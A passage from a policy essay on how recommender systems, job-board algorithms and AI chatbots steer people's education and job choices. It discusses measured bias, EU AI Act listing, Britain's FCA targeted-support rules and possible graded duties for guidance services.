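Kocher adds that changing the chatbot's instructions alone would not have been enough. However, a mother who asks for training that fits around her children's school day will get worse advice if the rewritten question leaves out her children. AMS seems to have recognised this, since one of its January changes improved answers to questions that mentioned childcare.

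The minister's reply gives the size of these tests but not their results, so it is unclear how much bias was left. In a second reply four days later, Kocher (2024) lists AMS's measures of the chatbot's success, which include the number of questions, the languages people use and the type of device. None records what people did after getting an answer.

By the end of January, people had asked 159,000 questions in more than 20 languages, about 10% of them in English. Many early users were probably just curious. If nearly all of the first 140,000 questions came after the launch, people asked around 8,000 a day until 20 January and fewer than 2,000 a day for the rest of the month. Kocher considers the chatbot especially useful for people who do not speak German. Before it existed, they would have had to search three German-only databases.

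AMS has kept the chatbot. According to an undated entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, its only major updates have been a redesign and the work on gender bias, and it might grow into a job adviser that also helps people develop skills. In an interview published by AMS, one of the service's officials presents the chatbot as a success. Neither source includes a repeat of the bias tests, although a paired audit would be cheap, both for this chatbot and for the GOV.UK assistant for job seekers. A department could take a thousand real questions, change the gender in each, and publish how often the suggestions changed.

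### Job adverts that mostly reach one sex

Job boards and social networks can steer people without giving advice in words. Zhang and Kuhn audited recommender systems on Chinese job boards using fictitious profiles that differed by gender. According to a summary by Shailya and colleagues, the systems steered people towards lower-paid jobs and smaller firms, largely because they used gender to match profiles to vacancies.

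Online adverts can have a similar effect even when the employer asks the platform to show them to everyone. Platforms usually sell each view of an advert in an automatic auction that takes into account how likely the person is to respond. Suppose an employer pays $1 for each click on an advert for a mechanic, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Showing the advert is then worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If a shoe company offers 1.5 cents to reach anybody, it outbids the employer for every woman, so no women see the vacancy even though they were predicted to be half as likely as men to click.

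Advertising prices can have the same result without any difference in clicks. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) cites Lambrecht and Tucker's 2019 finding that Facebook showed neutrally worded adverts for careers in science and technology disproportionately to men. They explained that other advertisers pay more to reach young women, so a system that picks the cheapest views shows the adverts to men.

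In the same year, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues published *Discrimination through Optimization*, for which they bought Facebook adverts for different jobs and gave them all the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, adverts for timber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. The researchers had not asked for either result, so Facebook's delivery system must have produced it.

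Two European equality bodies have since treated this as discrimination. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated by sex in showing job adverts to Dutch users. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and called the practice indirect discrimination, where a rule or system that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. Neither body can force Meta to change its system, and Meta rejected the French finding.

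Both bodies looked at who saw the adverts, while the AI Act classes targeted job adverts as high-risk because of their purpose. The evidence came from Global Witness, a campaign group that had bought job adverts on Facebook and recorded the share of men and women who saw each one. Users could hardly have gathered this evidence themselves.

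## What oversight the measured influence supports

A law could require operators to measure how their systems steer people, instead of leaving this to campaign groups. This would cost money, and the argument for supervising informational systems lightly is that they do too little harm to justify the expense. The experiments and audits let us test the four premises of that argument.

### The four premises against the evidence

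People are most able to refuse a tool's suggestions when the tool is optional and they can easily find the other options. In the trials, most people did refuse. Three-quarters of the French job seekers who received emails about promising employers never clicked on a link. But people don't always know what their other options are. When an American college sent students letters showing a loan of $0, many did not realise that they could borrow. Refusal also protects people less when they have to use the system. Danish benefit recipients had to log in to the official job site every week, so they saw its suggestions even if they didn't want them.

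It is harder to show that the freedom to refuse keeps influence small. The effects were usually small. Chile's page about graduate earnings shifted enrolment by about 1 percentage point, and the Danish job site shifted applications by less than that. But people were free to refuse in all these experiments, and the effects still ranged from nothing, for national reminders about American financial aid, to 9 points, for the loan offers. Something else must explain the range, most likely how much work people still had to do. A regulator can expect an ordinary list or message to change few people's choices, but should not assume the same of an assistant that fills in the application. No results are available yet from the trials that could show how generative AI advisers change recorded applications.

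A small influence can still do a lot of harm if a system has many users or sends them all to the same places. In Denmark, the benefit of advice disappeared once most job seekers in an area received it. But having many users also multiplies the benefits, and in studies that followed people over time, steering helped more often than it hurt. Students who received a loan offer earned more credits, and a few more people found work because of the Swedish job suggestions. Public bodies or colleges ran these systems with researchers, so the results are weak evidence about a site that sells the top positions in its listings.

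The principle that oversight should follow harm is reasonable but incomplete. One can object to language models that advise women to ask for lower salaries than men, even without knowing whether any women lost money. A rule against false statements about entry requirements does not depend on how many students believe them.

### An invented comparison

All the figures in this example are invented. A guidance site has 400,000 users who are leaving school, and its ranking changes the first choice of 2% of them, or 8,000 people. An admissions tool decides 2,000 borderline applications. By this count, the site affects four times as many people, yet the EU would put the heavier duties on the admissions tool.

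The count doesn't show whether the changes helped. If 60% of the 8,000 end up on a better course, 10% on a worse one and the rest on one about as good, the site has helped 4,800 people and harmed 800. If the admissions tool wrongly rejects 5% of its applicants, it harms 100. The site does more harm in total, but a rule that closed it would take a better course away from six people for each one it protected. A rule that led the operator to fix the ranking could help the 800 without making the others worse off.

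It also matters whether people can undo the change. If half of the 800 notice the problem before the deadline and edit their lists, the other 400 are still affected. A student who notices in her second year may have to start again and pay more fees. Some rejected applicants can apply elsewhere or try again the following year, so a refusal is not always harder to undo than a bad choice.

The university refused 100 people a place they deserved, while the site denied nobody anything. The count of 8,000 is useful for deciding how closely to watch the site, but it doesn't affect who should have a right of appeal.

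### Replies in favour of light rules

Defenders of light rules can accept all this and still argue that a student who takes poor advice has made her own choice, and that the state treats her as less capable than she is when it decides what she may hear about degrees. This is a strong argument against banning advice or requiring official approval for it, but a weak one against labels on paid listings, because a label gives her more information to base her choice on.

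Human advisers steer people too. A teacher may favour the university she went to, and parents may push medicine. Nobody audits them, so strict rules for software alone could send students back to advice that is no better and leaves no record. But an error in a popular assistant can reach millions of people, far more than the hundreds of pupils a counsellor advises. Software is also easier to check, because an auditor can ask it the same question a thousand times.

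Operators might also respond to new duties by withdrawing useful guidance. According to the UK government, a review of Britain's financial advice market found that firms were reluctant to offer guidance that could have been cheaper than full advice. A key reason was that they could not tell where helpful guidance ended and regulated advice began. This supports the objection, but the evidence concerns unclear rules, so a rule that firms understand may do less damage than a confusing one, even if it is somewhat stricter.

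The defenders are right that a suggestion is not a decision anyone can appeal. Students still need a way to report a false entry requirement, because it could mislead thousands of others, but an ordinary complaints form would be enough.

### Influence and autonomy

Like Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria director, a guidance site has to put something first, so a law could not sensibly require it to be neutral. That helps the case for light rules, but it also means an operator cannot claim that it merely shows people what is available, because it chose the order and can explain how.

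Hausman and Welch (2010), in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, distinguish between persuading someone with reasons and shaping her choice by exploiting flaws in how people decide. They argue that shaping reduces a person's control over her own deliberation, even if she can still choose otherwise. On this view, two effects of equal size can differ morally. Most of the effect of the American loan offers came from students realising they could borrow, which is a reason to reconsider, whereas a page break in a college ranking gives readers no information about the colleges on either side of it.

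This distinction is hard to apply to many real designs, because a student who picks the first course on a list may be saving effort or sensibly trusting whoever ranked the courses. Hausman and Welch's argument therefore more clearly supports telling her how the ranking works than banning rankings.

In *'Hypernudge'*, Yeung (2017) argues that personal data make nudging more powerful, because a system can keep rearranging the options in response to each person's behavior. If a student rejects three nursing courses, an assistant that aims to fill nursing places can use those refusals to choose a fourth course or a better argument, so her freedom to refuse helps it steer her. Yeung also doubts that asking people for consent to use their data protects them.

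So far, trials have not found that personalisation has such power. It made only a small difference in the British trial, but that was after a single conversation, and the model had not been given a commercial aim. Yeung's argument is already a good reason for outside inspection. When everyone sees a different list, users cannot easily find a pattern by comparing what they were shown.

### Keeping the line or extending the list

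One policy is to keep the current rules. Course and job recommenders for individuals would stay off the EU's high-risk list, and the AI Act's bans, its transparency duties, consumer law and data protection law would continue to apply. Providers would know their duties before launch, and small free tools would stay cheap to run. The main drawback is that nobody would have to measure how far a national guidance site steers people, test it for bias or even register it, so a regulator who wrongly believed the site's influence was harmless might never find out.

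A second policy is to add guidance systems to the high-risk list. The European Commission could do this without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a measure it can take under powers the legislators have given it. Advice on education falls within one of the list's areas, so the question would be whether it is as risky as the uses already listed. The table applies some of the criteria for judging this from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*.

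| What the Commission must consider | How course advice compares |
|---|---|
| How widely people use the system | Some assistants have millions of users |
| Harm so far, or significant concerns about it | Audits and complaints raise concerns, but there is little evidence of actual harm |
| Whether a human can override a recommendation | The student can ignore it |
| Whether people can reasonably opt out | Usually, unless a school or agency requires them to use it |
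| Imbalance of power, or vulnerability because of age or circumstances | Many users are teenagers or out of work |
| Whether people can easily reverse the outcome | Usually before the deadline, often not afterwards |
| Likely benefits | Several trials of earlier tools found benefits |

On these criteria, the case for listing all course advice is weak. A narrower entry would have a better chance, such as one for tools that a school or employment agency requires people to use.

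A delegated act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months under the amended text the European Union adopted in July 2026. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if doing so does not lower the overall level of protection. Article 7 applies only from 2 December 2027.

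The AI Act's high-risk list already covers one kind of advice to individuals, so leaving the final choice to the user does not always keep a system off the list. The European Commission counts an AI voter advice application as high-risk if it asks people about their views and shows them the party that matches best, because such recommendations "can steer preferences" towards a party. A platform that matches pupils to degrees works in much the same way, but the Act lists only systems intended to influence how people vote, not those intended to influence what they study. One could defend this difference on the grounds that a distorted election affects everyone.

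A listing could backfire. Under the voting rules, the Commission leaves out a general chatbot that clearly declines to give voting advice. If it treated course advice the same way, a company could keep its assistant off the list by making it refuse to discuss which degree to choose. Students with no other adviser would lose the most. Some providers might also replace their AI with a fixed questionnaire, which the Act may not cover and which would not necessarily steer anyone less.

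### How Britain grades financial guidance

A third policy is to impose duties that increase with a system's likely influence. Britain does something similar for advice about pensions and investments. The table combines rules described in the UK government's *Targeted Support Consultation Response* (2025) and in guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator.

| Level | What the customer receives | What the firm must do |
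|---|---|---|
| Guidance | General information, signposting to an adviser, or a recommendation of a type of account | It needs no authorisation |
| Targeted support | A suggestion designed for people in similar circumstances | Get permission, and explain the nature and limits of the service with each suggestion |
| Regulated advice | For example, a recommendation of a particular investment to a particular person | Get permission to advise, and recommend only what is suitable |

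The middle level is new. The FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) set out its rules, which took effect on 6 April 2026. A targeted suggestion would have met the legal definition of a personal recommendation, so the government made it a separate activity.

Under the FCA's *PERG 8.30B Personal recommendations* (2018), a recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the customer or bases it on her circumstances. Whether it meets this test depends largely on what a reasonable customer would think. Highlighting one product with the words "people like you tend to buy this product" is an implicit recommendation. A disclaimer does not stop a recommendation from being personal if the firm also tells the customer the product would suit her. A firm that claims to have considered her circumstances is making a personal recommendation even if it ignored them.

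The British test differs from the AI Act, which starts from the purpose the provider declares. In education, that test would treat a list of every law degree in Leeds as guidance, because anyone who chose the same subject and city would see the same list. An assistant that remembered a student's grades and told her nursing would suit her would be making a personal recommendation. So would one that told every student the same thing but invented a personal reason for each.

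According to Linklaters' *Target support is coming*, the FCA also bans commissions on targeted support, with a narrow exception for annuity brokers, and makes firms disclose when a product's price differs between targeted support and another route. Firms must also define what would leave customers better off and have evidence of the results, according to Lovegrove in *FCA confirms targeted support framework under PS25/22*.

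The FCA was stricter about choices that people cannot reverse. An annuity turns pension savings into a guaranteed income, usually for life. In its 2025 consultation, the FCA said that firms should not suggest a particular annuity without personalised data, because it is "a lifelong product that is irreversible", Brown reports in *Targeted support*. Firms would instead have to send people to a public comparison tool. The FCA softened its annuity rules later that year, but the same principle would apply to choosing a degree that is expensive to leave.

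Britain relaxed its rules to create this middle level because so few people were getting advice. Only 9% of adults received financial advice in the year to May 2024, according to mallowstreet's *FCA shares ‘near final’ rules for targeted support*, and the FCA thinks firms could offer targeted support to at least 18 million people within a decade. That forecast is uncertain, and the Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the FCA on consumers' interests, pointed to take-up estimates from 0.9 million to 13 million. Professional Adviser's *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation* (2026) reports that 13 firms had applied for permission to offer targeted support by 1 July 2026.

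Critics think the middle level will mostly help firms sell. The Financial Inclusion Centre's *FCA consultation CP25/17 on ‘targeted support’* compares it to electronic cold calling and argues that firms want to sell more high-cost products with less risk of paying compensation. A recommender run by a university that needs to fill places would have a similar conflict of interest. It is too early to know whether targeted support leaves customers better off.

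General-purpose chatbots are a gap in this system. The FCA holds that their users are not receiving regulated advice. The solicitor Fatchett disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026). The FCA-commissioned Mills Review found that such systems shape consumers' decisions even though the rules don't cover them. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), it proposed a short review of the problem within three to six months but did not recommend extending the rules. In October 2026 an FCA official said that the regulator would not press for new legislation on AI, as Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports.

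TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* warns that this could put regulated firms at a disadvantage against AI companies with similar influence. Specialist guidance sites in education could face the same disadvantage if duties applied to them but not to the chatbots that many students ask first.

### What could trigger extra duties

Nobody can measure a system's influence before it has users, so graded rules need triggers that a provider can check in advance. The table lists five.

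| Trigger | What a regulator would check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many people use the service each year | A small service may be its users' only adviser |
| Personalisation | Whether the service uses facts about a person, or appears to | Knowing a student's grades can make advice better and less biased |
| Public or compulsory setting | Whether a public body offers the tool or anyone requires people to use it | The duties could discourage public bodies from offering free tools |
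| Paid placement | Whether anyone pays to appear or to rank higher | Colleges can also spend money on making AI systems mention them |
| Choices that are hard to undo | Whether users are about to apply, enrol or sign a contract | Changing course is much easier in some countries than in others |

A student newspaper's list of local courses would probably meet none of these conditions and so have no new duties. France's MonProjetSup would have some duties, because it personalises its suggestions and reaches pupils through their schools. A commercial site with millions of users that sold the top positions in its listings just before a deadline would have the most duties.

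The measured influence supports graded duties better than either of the other policies. Systems that the AI Act treats alike had very different effects, so one level of supervision for all of them would be too heavy for some or too light for others. The exact thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, and providers would try to stay just below them. No study has tested whether these five triggers predict influence well, so regulators should revise them as results come in.

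### Matching duties to failures

An outcome experiment, such as a randomised trial comparing ranked and alphabetical lists, is the most direct way to find out how far a service steers people. Small services have too few users for a precise estimate, so a duty to run such experiments makes sense only for large ones.

Large online services already run similar tests to increase clicks, so much of the extra cost would come from tracking applications and dropout. That takes years and requires access to sensitive records. Experiments can also miss changes that cancel out. If a ranking moves 500 students from physics to law and another 500 from law to physics, neither total changes. An operator might also explain away an awkward result. The Financial Services Consumer Panel wanted the FCA to decide, before targeted support began, which warning signs would prompt action, and a guidance service could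 do the same.

Paired audits are a better way to find bias. They are cheap enough to repeat after each update, but someone has to decide which differences are justified. A parent who mentions childcare, for example, should get different suggestions. Under the amended AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents that providers keep under the Act. The provider of an unlisted guidance tool has to keep very few such documents, so equality bodies would need a further power or would have to test the tool from outside.

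Operators could also disclose what their rankings are designed to achieve and who pays them. A job board might state that it ranks vacancies by how likely a person is to click on them, which would help someone who assumed that it ranked them by her chance of being hired. Such a statement takes little effort to provide, but people may overlook it, as many Chilean students seem to have overlooked their leaflets. A chatbot's purpose is also harder to describe because it may have no explicit ranking formula, but its operator could at least publish any instruction to favour particular colleges or employers.

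Showing alternatives beside a recommendation would help with omissions. An assistant that suggests one nursing degree could also name a cheaper one and one closer to home, and link to the full list. But the operator also chooses the alternatives, and could pick unattractive ones to make its favourite look better. Extra information can also weaken advice, as seems to have happened when the Danish job site showed people both its messages at once.

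Researchers and regulators could use a public register to see which systems exist, who runs them and roughly how many people use them. The EU could add large guidance services to its existing database at little cost, since it has already simplified the entries for some systems (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). But registration alone does not protect anyone, and it could make an untested system look officially approved.

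Referral to a human adviser suits students who are confused or about to make a choice that is hard to undo. It is the most expensive of these duties. Offering it to 8,000 people would cost roughly $770,000 at the price of the group counselling in the Chilean trial. Some students would not turn up, and human advisers have biases too. A referral also doesn't help if no adviser is available, so a regulator that required one would have to make sure that someone paid for the advisers.
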